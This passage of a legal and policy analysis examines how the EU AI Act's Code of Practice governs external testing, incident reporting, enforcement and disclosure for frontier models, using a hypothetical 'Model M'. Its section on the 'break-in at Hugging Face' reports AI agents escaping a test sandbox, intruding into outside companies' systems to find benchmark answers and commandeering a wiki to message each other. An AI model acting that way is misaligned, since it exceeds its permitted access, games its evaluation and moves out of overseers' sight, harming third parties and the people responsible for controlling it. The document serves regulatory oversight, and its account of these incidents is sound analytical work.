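Microsoft opposed the requirement. Its German subsidiary sent statements on the Code to the federal economics ministry in February and April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). The April statement, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It added that there were few qualified assessors, the science was immature and compulsory assessments would use up limited safety resources.

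The legal argument is sound as a reading of the Act, but it does not rule out a voluntary code that asks for more. Microsoft, which later signed the code, had instead suggested encouraging outside assessment when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own and qualified assessors were available. A company with a strong internal team would never have met the second condition, however risky its model. Expertise also does not remove the conflict of interest.

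Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, made that conflict central to their case for compulsory assessment. They argued that testers of general-purpose models have wide discretion over methods, which gives them many ways to bias the outcome. They also noted that EU law already requires outside scrutiny of medical devices, some machines and very large online platforms. Their examples of corporate failure, Enron and Wirecard, are less helpful because external checks failed there too. Outside auditors had approved both companies' accounts for years.

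The two sides also disagreed about cost. Soder and Oueslati consider it minimal compared with what large developers spend on training, and a rough calculation for Model M supports them. If five outside testers worked for 20 days at EUR 1,500 a day on each of the Code's four main risks, their fees would total EUR 600,000. Training took about 20 million chip-hours, which would cost EUR 40 million at an assumed EUR 2 an hour, so the fees would be 1.5 per cent of that amount. This calculation excludes computing for the tests, security and the provider's staff time. The burden would also be heavier for a smaller company.

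In response to concerns about a shortage of evaluators, Soder and Oueslati argued that a firm requirement would create demand and encourage new organisations to enter the market. They proposed exempting providers only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator, which is close to the 20-day call in the final Code. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and public bodies to fund them, but Appendix 3.5 includes neither proposal.

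Microsoft's earlier statement, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request, along with time, computing budgets and engineering support. The company argued that this went far beyond existing practice, in which selected assessors received access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It preferred outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses). The final Code kept the support but allows security measures to vary with the depth of access. It lists bug bounties as an example of monitoring after release and as a way to test the security of public-facing services, but not as a substitute for outside evaluators. Bug bounties can attract many attackers, but these attackers usually see the model with its safeguards on, so they cannot tell the AI Office how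 dangerous the model would be without those safeguards.

Evaluators have their own reasons to want firmer rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal whose contributors include staff of the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also calls for alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and for a body to oversee the auditors.

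Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go well beyond Appendix 3.5, examining a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Signatories could adopt some of the proposed safeguards for independence now by writing them into contracts.

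### What evaluators received in practice

Evaluators have often had less time than the 20 business days the Code suggests. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. That is at most a quarter of the suggested time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 20 days include design and analysis, some of which evaluators can do without access to the model.

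*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's reports as evidence of what developers had allowed METR to examine as of 2026. Most outside evaluators still tested models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. But METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had also tested versions that refused few or no requests, and METR had tested advanced models that developers were using internally.

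Two further engagements gave outsiders access to developers' internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

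Neither engagement tested a new model before release, so they are not evidence of how signatories carry out Appendix 3.5. But they show that the length of a visit is a poor measure of access. Six days in a developer's offices without access to the model may answer some questions about an incident, but would help little in finding out whether Model M can write attack code.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators show the developer a draft before publication and allow it to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affected the conclusions. Model M's provider could accept the same terms for pre-release tests, for which the Code has no detailed rule on redaction.

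The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to employees'. This arrangement could meet Appendix 3.5 if the evaluators tested the model for a systemic risk and the contract protected their judgement. A review of monitoring software alone would not count as a model evaluation. Long stays might also make it harder for evaluators to satisfy the ban on operational dependence if they came to rely on the company's staff, computers and offices for most of their work.

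## Filing the report, updating it and answering the AI Office

Measures 7.5 to 7.7 of the Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, require Model M's provider, as a signatory, to deliver its Model Report to the AI Office and keep it up to date. Under Measure 7.5, the report must also explain any material change the model brings to the wider landscape of systemic risk. For example, if Model M's chain of thought were much harder for people to read than its predecessor's, the provider should tell the AI Office, because monitoring that relies on reading it would work less well.

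### Model M's calendar

The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 February 2027 | External evaluators test the model | 20 business days, the Code's guideline for most evaluations |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework | Two weeks before release, or four weeks after notifying the Commission if that is earlier |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation on 15 February |
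| 1 March | Release; Model Report due | No redactions except those that national security laws require |
| 22 March | Latest date for a delayed Model Report | Interim report sent without delay; AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith |
| 1 September | Next regular update | Model M is still among the provider's most capable models on the market, and no exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | Assessment of the Framework | Earlier if the provider has reason to think the Framework, or its own adherence to it, is no longer adequate |

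The Framework is "confirmed" when it has all the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Model M's Framework was probably due before the 15 February deadline, because the provider should have notified the Commission before the large pre-training run began. If it did so on 5 October 2026, the Framework was due by 2 November. The February deadline would matter only if the provider notified the Commission after 18 January 2027. A company with earlier models on the market will usually have a Framework already and need only keep it up to date.

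The provider has little time at the end of February, because the external tests finish on a Friday and the release is on the following Monday. A signatory may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. The 20 days for external tests include time for analysis, so the plan can work if the testers stop attacking the model about a week before the end. If they reported 18 successes in 400 attempts on the last afternoon, the provider would have one weekend to decide whether to postpone the release. The provider also installed its new output filter on 2 February, the second day of the external tests, so the testers should record which attempts came before it.

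The three extra weeks until 22 March wouldn't solve this problem, because they delay only the delivery of the report. The provider must still complete its risk assessment before release. The extra time would mainly help a company that has finished its tests and needs to write them up.

An interim report has to contain only the reasons for release and the changes to the risk landscape, so it can leave out the test results, the sample transcripts and the external evaluators' reports. For up to three weeks, the AI Office might therefore know why the provider considers Model M safe but not have the evidence, while customers are already using the model. The Code doesn't say how the AI Office should communicate its view of the provider's good faith, so the provider would be wise to ask for that view in writing before 1 March.

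The six-month rule has three exceptions. The provider can skip the September update if:

- Model M's capabilities, tendencies and the tools or access available to it have not changed since the last report
- the provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- Model M is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk identified

If the provider delivered the full report on 22 March, it could argue that the six months end on 22 September. The Code does not specify when the six months start, so 1 September is the safer date.

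An updated report must rest on a new full risk assessment, although the provider can reuse parts of the old one that are still appropriate. If the provider needed another 20-day evaluation, it would have to start by 4 August to finish before 1 September. A new 20-day public call for external evaluators would have to open by 7 July. The updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what the provider changed and why.

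### Events that require an earlier update

A signatory must update its report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for treating the risks as acceptable. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds, which could arise for Model M as follows:

1. A condition that the provider named in its report comes true, such as the publication of a reliable jailbreak.
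2. The model changes materially, for instance because further training makes it better at finding software flaws.
3. Its use changes materially. A customer might connect it to the control systems of a power company.
4. A serious incident or a near miss occurs, involving either Model M or a similar model.
5. New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

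The words "or a similar model" make the fourth example broad. If another company's model broke out of its test environment, Model M's provider would have to consider whether its own model could do the same.

The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must complete the assessment and the update before the change reaches the market. For example, it could not let Model M run code on users' computers in April and test the consequences in May. For events outside the provider's control, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" without specifying how long that is. Once the provider has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

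Serious incidents also require a separate report with firmer deadlines. These run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft of model parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
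| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send a further report at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. A near miss requires no incident report, but it may require an update to the Model Report.

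### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are a useful test of these rules. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, could exploit software flaws. According to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, the company ran the test without the usual safeguards to find the limits of the models' abilities.

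Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July, during the evaluation. An agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. The models then entered Hugging Face's production systems to look for the solution to their benchmark. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the models' actions. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

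OpenAI's agents were also involved in two earlier incidents that became public later. In the spring they took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Independent researchers reported that in May the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI described the activity at RubyGems as harmless and could not confirm the attempted exploit. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

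The public record of what the companies filed is incomplete:

| Incident | Known contact with the Commission |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Officials said on 31 July that Anthropic had informed them before going public |
| German wiki | A spokesman confirmed an incident report by early September but would not give its date; a later press account says OpenAI did not report the incident |
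| RubyGems | A spokesman said in September that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on a Reuters report, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* conflict over the wiki. The Reuters account is stronger on this point because it attributes the confirmation to a spokesman, Thomas Regnier. Euractiv's article appeared later, but it mentions the wiki only in passing and attributes the statement to no one.

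OpenAI probably met the five-day deadline for an initial report on the Hugging Face incident. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that both companies had contacted them before the incidents became public, so OpenAI must have done so by 21 July. It would have missed the deadline only if it had known of its models' involvement before 16 July, or if its first message lacked the information that the Code requires.

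None of these statements mentions an updated Model Report, but OpenAI could have filed one confidentially. Whether it had to file one depends on the model.

There is a strong case for updating the Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The break-in was a serious incident involving that model, and loss of control is one of the Code's four main risks. OpenAI could reply that it had switched the safeguards off, so the incident did not undermine its reasons for considering the public version safe. That argument is reasonable for the risk of customers misusing the model for hacking. It is weaker for loss of control, because nobody had asked these agents to attack an outside company and the Model Report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop and evaluate other models. If GPT-5.6 Sol came from a model that was on the market before August 2025, an update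 would not be due yet, because the Act's transitional rule would give OpenAI until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI did not need to file a Model Report for the unreleased model in July, because signatories file one only when they place a model on the market. If OpenAI later released it in the EU, the first report should cover the incident. Other signatories with similar models had reason to check whether their reports were still accurate.

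Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an incident of this kind. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, treats the July test as exempt because it was internal and the model was unreleased. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had duties. On the facts OpenAI has given, the association is right about that model, and cep's argument holds only for the unreleased one. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official has gone further and argued that the Act can apply whenever a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this.

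Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only an unreleased model would be harder to bring under the Act, although the Code's signatories have promised to manage risks during development as well.

### The AI Office's powers

The Commission exercises its powers through the AI Office, and each successive step gives the Commission more control over the provider. For Model M, the Commission might first ask about the 12 successful attacks and later order the provider to withdraw the model.

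Article 91 allows the Commission to request the technical file and any other information it needs to check compliance. As Mondaq explains, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask Model M's provider for all 1,000 transcripts or its contract with its external testers.

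If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets the rules for these evaluations. The rules give the Commission much more access than external testers get under the Code. It may demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, including everything the provider's employees can use. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

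Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the implementing act also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

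Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that the provider's information was incomplete or misleading.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. If Model M's provider had a turnover of EUR 2 billion, it could be fined up to EUR 60 million. For a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million, the maximum would be EUR 15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules on testing and documentation, failing to answer a request properly,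 refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. It has five years to do so, counted from the end of the breach if it continued or recurred.

In practice, corrective orders may be a bigger threat than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt a company more than a single payment. For Model M's provider, a few weeks off the EU market could well cost more than a modest fine.

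### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used Article 91 in August 2026, but accounts differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. An interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, rules out the later date. In the interview, published on 26 August, she said the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen also posted about AI Act enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), which may explain the confusion.

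Her interview gives the week but not the day. The date of 24 August comes from Mätzler, a lawyer who quotes the requests' title and whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The date is consistent with everything the Commission has said.

The title was "Simple request for information", so these were probably not formal decisions. The Commission has not specified the form in its public statements, and in mid-October the form of any letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was still not public. In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but it describes requests to model providers as legally binding.

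A provider should therefore not ignore a request because it is called "simple". Article 101 makes failure to comply with a request under Article 91 punishable, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider for a refusal alone. Euractiv reports instead that the Commission sends a second request if a company does not answer the first, and that the company risks a fine only after that. Both accounts could be correct if the Commission can impose a fine after the first request but chooses to send a reminder before doing so.

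The AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data. It asked some providers of the most advanced models about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside testers and how they took account of outsiders' safety recommendations. The Code lets providers describe their own conduct on these points, among others, so the AI Office was checking a weakness in the reports.

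The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office judged that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified the report. The report is plausible given the summer's incidents, but it doesn't establish that both companies were among the August recipients.

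On 9 October the scientific panel met to discuss incidents involving loss of control. Virkkunen told the panel that the questions about security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An information request is a preliminary step and does not open formal proceedings, although Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies. As of mid-October, the Commission had announced no infringement finding or sanction.

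### Whether the AI Office can check the reports

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* gives a similar figure of 36 for the evaluation unit.

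Suppose ten signatories each released two covered models a year and updated each Model Report once. The AI Office would receive 40 reports a year, counting updates. If a team of 36 people each worked 220 days a year, they would have 7,920 working days, or 198 for each report. By this rough estimate, they would have enough time to read each report closely, ask questions and examine hundreds of transcripts.

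The unit has too few staff to repeat all the tests. In the earlier estimate for Model M, five outside testers worked for 20 days on each of four risks, or 400 working days in total. At that rate, the whole unit could test fewer than 20 models a year, even if it read no reports, answered no complaints and investigated no incidents. The Office can probably judge whether a report is complete and consistent, but it will have to choose a few models for its own tests.

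The AI Office can get help with this work. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides support, and the 60 experts on the scientific panel also advise on methods for evaluating models. The European Commission appoints the experts in a personal capacity for two years. Most also have university jobs, so the panel has less time available than its size suggests. Three of the experts, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

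Access to models was an obstacle before August. EFE reported on 23 July that ENISA could analyse Anthropic's Mythos model, but that the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests. The Commission can now demand access under Article 92 rather than negotiate for it.

Finding independent testers may be harder. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with the provider, or with another provider, during at least the previous 12 months. The security firm that tested Model M in February 2027 would have to disclose that work if the Commission wanted to hire it before March 2028, as would a firm that had tested only a competitor's model. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. If it did, the Commission could not hire many of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models.

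### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also needs information that providers do not volunteer. Outside researchers made the RubyGems incident public, and the Office did not learn of it from a formal OpenAI report. The Office has opened three channels for people who suspect a breach of the Act, which differ in who may use them and for what.

| Channel | Users | Covers the duties on model testing? | Anonymous? |
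|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees and contractors | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Yes, under Article 89(2) | No |

If an employee of Model M's provider knew that reviewers had recorded successful attacks as failures, they could anonymously tell the AI Office through the whistleblower tool and answer its questions through a secure inbox. A contractor who had tested the model could do the same. Such a report could expose errors that five random transcripts would almost certainly not show.

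The legal-research firm that builds on Model M could file a downstream complaint if it found that users could easily get past the safeguards. It would have to identify itself, explain its reasons and attach any evidence it had. A firm that depends on the provider for its main product might hesitate to complain.

An ordinary user who found the same weakness could not use the general complaints tool to allege inadequate testing, because the tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The user could report the weakness to the provider or publish it. Signatories must look for signs of serious incidents in press reports, research papers and social media, so a public post about an attack that caused serious harm might lead to a report to the AI Office.

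## What reaches the public

By the end of March 2027, the AI Office will know a good deal about Model M, but everyone else will depend largely on what the provider publishes. The table shows who is entitled to see each item in the provider's records, assuming the provider has signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, by Samwald and colleagues. The provider may still disclose items marked "No".

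| Item | AI Office, automatically | AI Office, on request | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Yes, in the Model Report | Detailed description in the technical file | No | No |
| Results | All results relevant to understanding systemic risks | Any others in the technical file | A general account of the model's limitations, without figures | High-level description of the risk assessment, where Measure 10.2 applies |
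| Sample transcripts | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, plus any that materially inform the understanding of a risk | A larger random sample | No | No |
| Outside testers' identity | In practice yes, because the provider must explain its choice | Contracts and fees | No | No |
| Testers' access and resources | Yes, from the provider or the outside testers | Supporting records | No | No |
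| Outside testers' reports | Available reports, within existing confidentiality duties | Other documents the Office needs to check compliance | Only if the testers or the provider publish them | Only if the testers or the provider publish them |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification | Records of key decisions | No | No |

If a provider has not signed the Code of Practice, the public would see only what the company volunteers, because the Act has no equivalent of the Code's Measure 10.2.

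### The wording of Measure 10.2

Signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition determines both whether they publish anything and how much. The measure does not specify who judges what is necessary, so the signatory decides first and the AI Office can challenge the decision later.

It makes sense to treat publication as normal for a model that goes beyond its predecessors, and to expect a provider that publishes nothing to explain why. A provider could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but then the measure would have almost no effect and the exemption for similarly safe or safer models would be pointless. Publication is necessary for Model M, for example, because the legal-research firm could add its own filter if it knew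 that the safeguards sometimes failed against requests for attack code.

The provider may remove material from the summary to keep its safeguards effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The first ground would cover the trick behind nine of the 12 successful attacks. The second could be very wide, because the Code does not define the phrase. A poor test result is commercially sensitive in that it might put customers off. Removing it for that reason would defeat the measure's purpose, but the provider does not have to mark its removals, so readers would not know that anything was missing.

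What remains must include "high-level descriptions" of the results of the risk assessment and of the safety and security measures. For Model M, the provider could write:

> We assessed Model M for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and judged all of them acceptable. Our safeguards include refusal training, output filters and strict limits on access to the model's parameters.

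These two sentences arguably meet the minimum, but a reader would not learn from them that red teaming took place. The provider could add that employees got past the cyber safeguards in 12 of 1,000 attempts before it installed another filter. This would give readers much more information about the risk without showing an attacker how to repeat the attempts.

Measure 10.2 does not expressly require a signatory to publish:

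- the names of external testers, or whether there were any
- the time and access the testers had
- the methods, the scores or the version of the model
- the reasons for releasing the model
- a notice that it has decided not to publish a summary, and why

The last omission makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a provider has complied. A missing summary could mean that the model is similarly safe or safer, that the provider considers publication unnecessary, that the Act's transitional rule still applies to the model, or that the provider has broken its commitment. The provider might also still be writing the summary, since the measure sets no date for publishing it.

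The duty also covers updates, so if the provider revises Model M's report in September 2027, it must also consider revising the summary. The exemption for Frameworks is narrower than the one for Model Reports, because a signatory may keep its Framework private on this ground only if all its models are similarly safe or safer. A company with even one frontier model therefore cannot use it.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for providers to publish both their frameworks and their safety reports "to increase public transparency", according to *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The final Code calls for providers to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where necessary.

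The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements" and required providers to disclose only contact details. That criticism would be too harsh for the final safety chapter, which provides for summaries, but a signatory with a narrow view of what is necessary could still publish very little.

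### What signatories have published

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how it had adapted to the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The document refers to the system cards OpenAI publishes with major releases, its 2023 Preparedness Framework and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, but does not mention a public summary of any Model Report.

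OpenAI's newer framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers half of Measure 10.2, describing itself as the "publicly available summary" of the Framework that the Code requires. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report and also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting", but it does not call the system cards the summary of the Model Report. It also equates the Model Report with the transparency report that Californian law requires, although that does not mean the public receives everything the AI Office does.

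Publication has already made some useful comparisons possible. OpenAI's text differs from the Code in at least three places:

- **Updates.** OpenAI's exception from six-monthly updates depends only on whether a model's capabilities have "materially" changed, and omits the Code's conditions on tendencies, tools and access. If a model gained a new tool but no new ability, the Code could require an update that OpenAI's text would not, unless the company thought the change undermined its case for release.
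- **Outside testing.** The Code normally requires independent external evaluators. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, who may include such evaluators.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The Code requires an estimate of every systemic risk, including this one. OpenAI makes estimates for the other three main risks but is still developing its approach to manipulation, which it thinks it can often address better by monitoring a model after release.

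These differences are specific enough for a researcher to ask OpenAI about and for the AI Office to check, but they do not prove that OpenAI has broken the Code. The document is a summary, and the full Framework or the company's practice may be stricter.

Anthropic also has two frameworks. According to its Transparency Hub, the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary safety policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is the compliance document for California's law "and other regulatory requirements" and covers the Code's four main risks. For individual models, Anthropic publishes system cards, which include the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models and are subject to outside review.

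Google has kept a single framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of it on 17 April 2026. The company directs readers to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, for example, explains how the company used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to identify ways the model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The report calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

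| Company | Published frameworks | Reports on models | Presented as a summary under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; Frontier Governance Framework | System cards | Frontier Governance Framework only |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework | System cards; Risk Reports | None named in the Transparency Hub |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Safety reports; model cards | None named on its frontier safety page |

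xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, had a Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Meta had published a Frontier AI Framework a month earlier, although it has not signed the Code. A published framework is therefore not a sign that a company has accepted the Code's duties.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, considers separate compliance frameworks unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one, since a single framework is easier for readers to follow. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a system card organised around the Preparedness Framework might not address every risk in the Code. The commentary is more critical of Google's commitment to outside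 scrutiny, which allows the company to involve external parties "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information.

In these documents, none of the three companies presents a system card as the summary of a Model Report. A card could still fulfil Measure 10.2, which does not prescribe a title or format. A reader would have to check whether the card covers every systemic risk the company identified and describes both its safety and security measures. A card that reported the red teaming in detail but did not explain how the company protects the model's parameters would probably not fulfil Measure 10.2.

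### The training-data summary

The Act requires more public disclosure about training data. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. Providers must do this even if they have not signed the Code and even if publication is not necessary to reduce a risk. They must follow a template that the AI Office developed separately from the Code, as the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* explains. The duty also applies to providers of free and open-source models who do not have to produce a technical file.

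Anyone will therefore have a legal right to read in broad terms what Model M was trained on, but not to know that 12 attacks on it succeeded. The training summary is public because, according to Recital 107 of the Act, it is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, which they cannot do without knowing whose work a company used. For testing, the Act relies on the Commission to act on the public's behalf.

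A duty to publish does not guarantee that developers will explain much. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act in repositories created up to 2 September 2026. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards, over a million discussions and more than 70 million recorded changes, and had 1,568 relevant records after removing false matches and non-English texts. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible and seldom how the developer had complied. The study does not measure compliance, because a developer can publish a proper training summary without naming the Act, and most models on the platform do not carry systemic risk.

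### Article 78 and requests for documents

Articles 53 and 55 apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the documents that providers give the Commission, and the Code applies them to everything signatories send. Under Article 78, the Commission and others involved in enforcing the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public security, among other interests. These rules restrict the people who receive the information and do not stop Model M's provider from publishing its own Model Report.

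A journalist could try requesting the Model Report under another EU law, Regulation 1049/2001. It gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the Union, a right of access to documents held by the EU institutions, including those sent by companies. The right applies to the Model Report once the AI Office has received it, but normally not to the technical file, because the provider keeps that file until the Office asks for it.

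Even if the report is within the scope of the law, the Commission can refuse access to protect commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any competing public interest. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. For Model M, these rules would probably protect the successful transcripts and the provider's development plans. The Commission would find it harder to justify withholding the number of attempts and the success rate.

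The Commission might try to avoid this page-by-page examination. EU courts have allowed it to presume that whole categories of documents, including its merger and cartel files, are confidential. It could argue that Model Reports come from a similar supervisory relationship and that Article 78 confirms this.

The journalist could cite *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2020. A drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a redacted report on a clinical trial. The Court held that the agency did not have to presume such reports confidential, and that the company had to show specifically how disclosure would harm it. Like the trial report, a Model Report gives a regulator the results of a company's tests of its own product. But a Model Report contains information that could help attackers, and the AI Office uses it for continuing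 supervision, not for a single authorisation decision.

A request for Model M's entire report would therefore probably fail, but the journalist might succeed by asking only for the changelog, the names of the external evaluators and the table of success rates. If the Commission registered the request on 5 April 2027, its first answer would be due by 26 April, or by 17 May if it extended the deadline, ignoring public holidays. If the Commission refused, the journalist could ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court. A court case could easily last longer than the model stays on the market, so the right of access is a poor substitute for routine publication.

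### The dispute over secrecy

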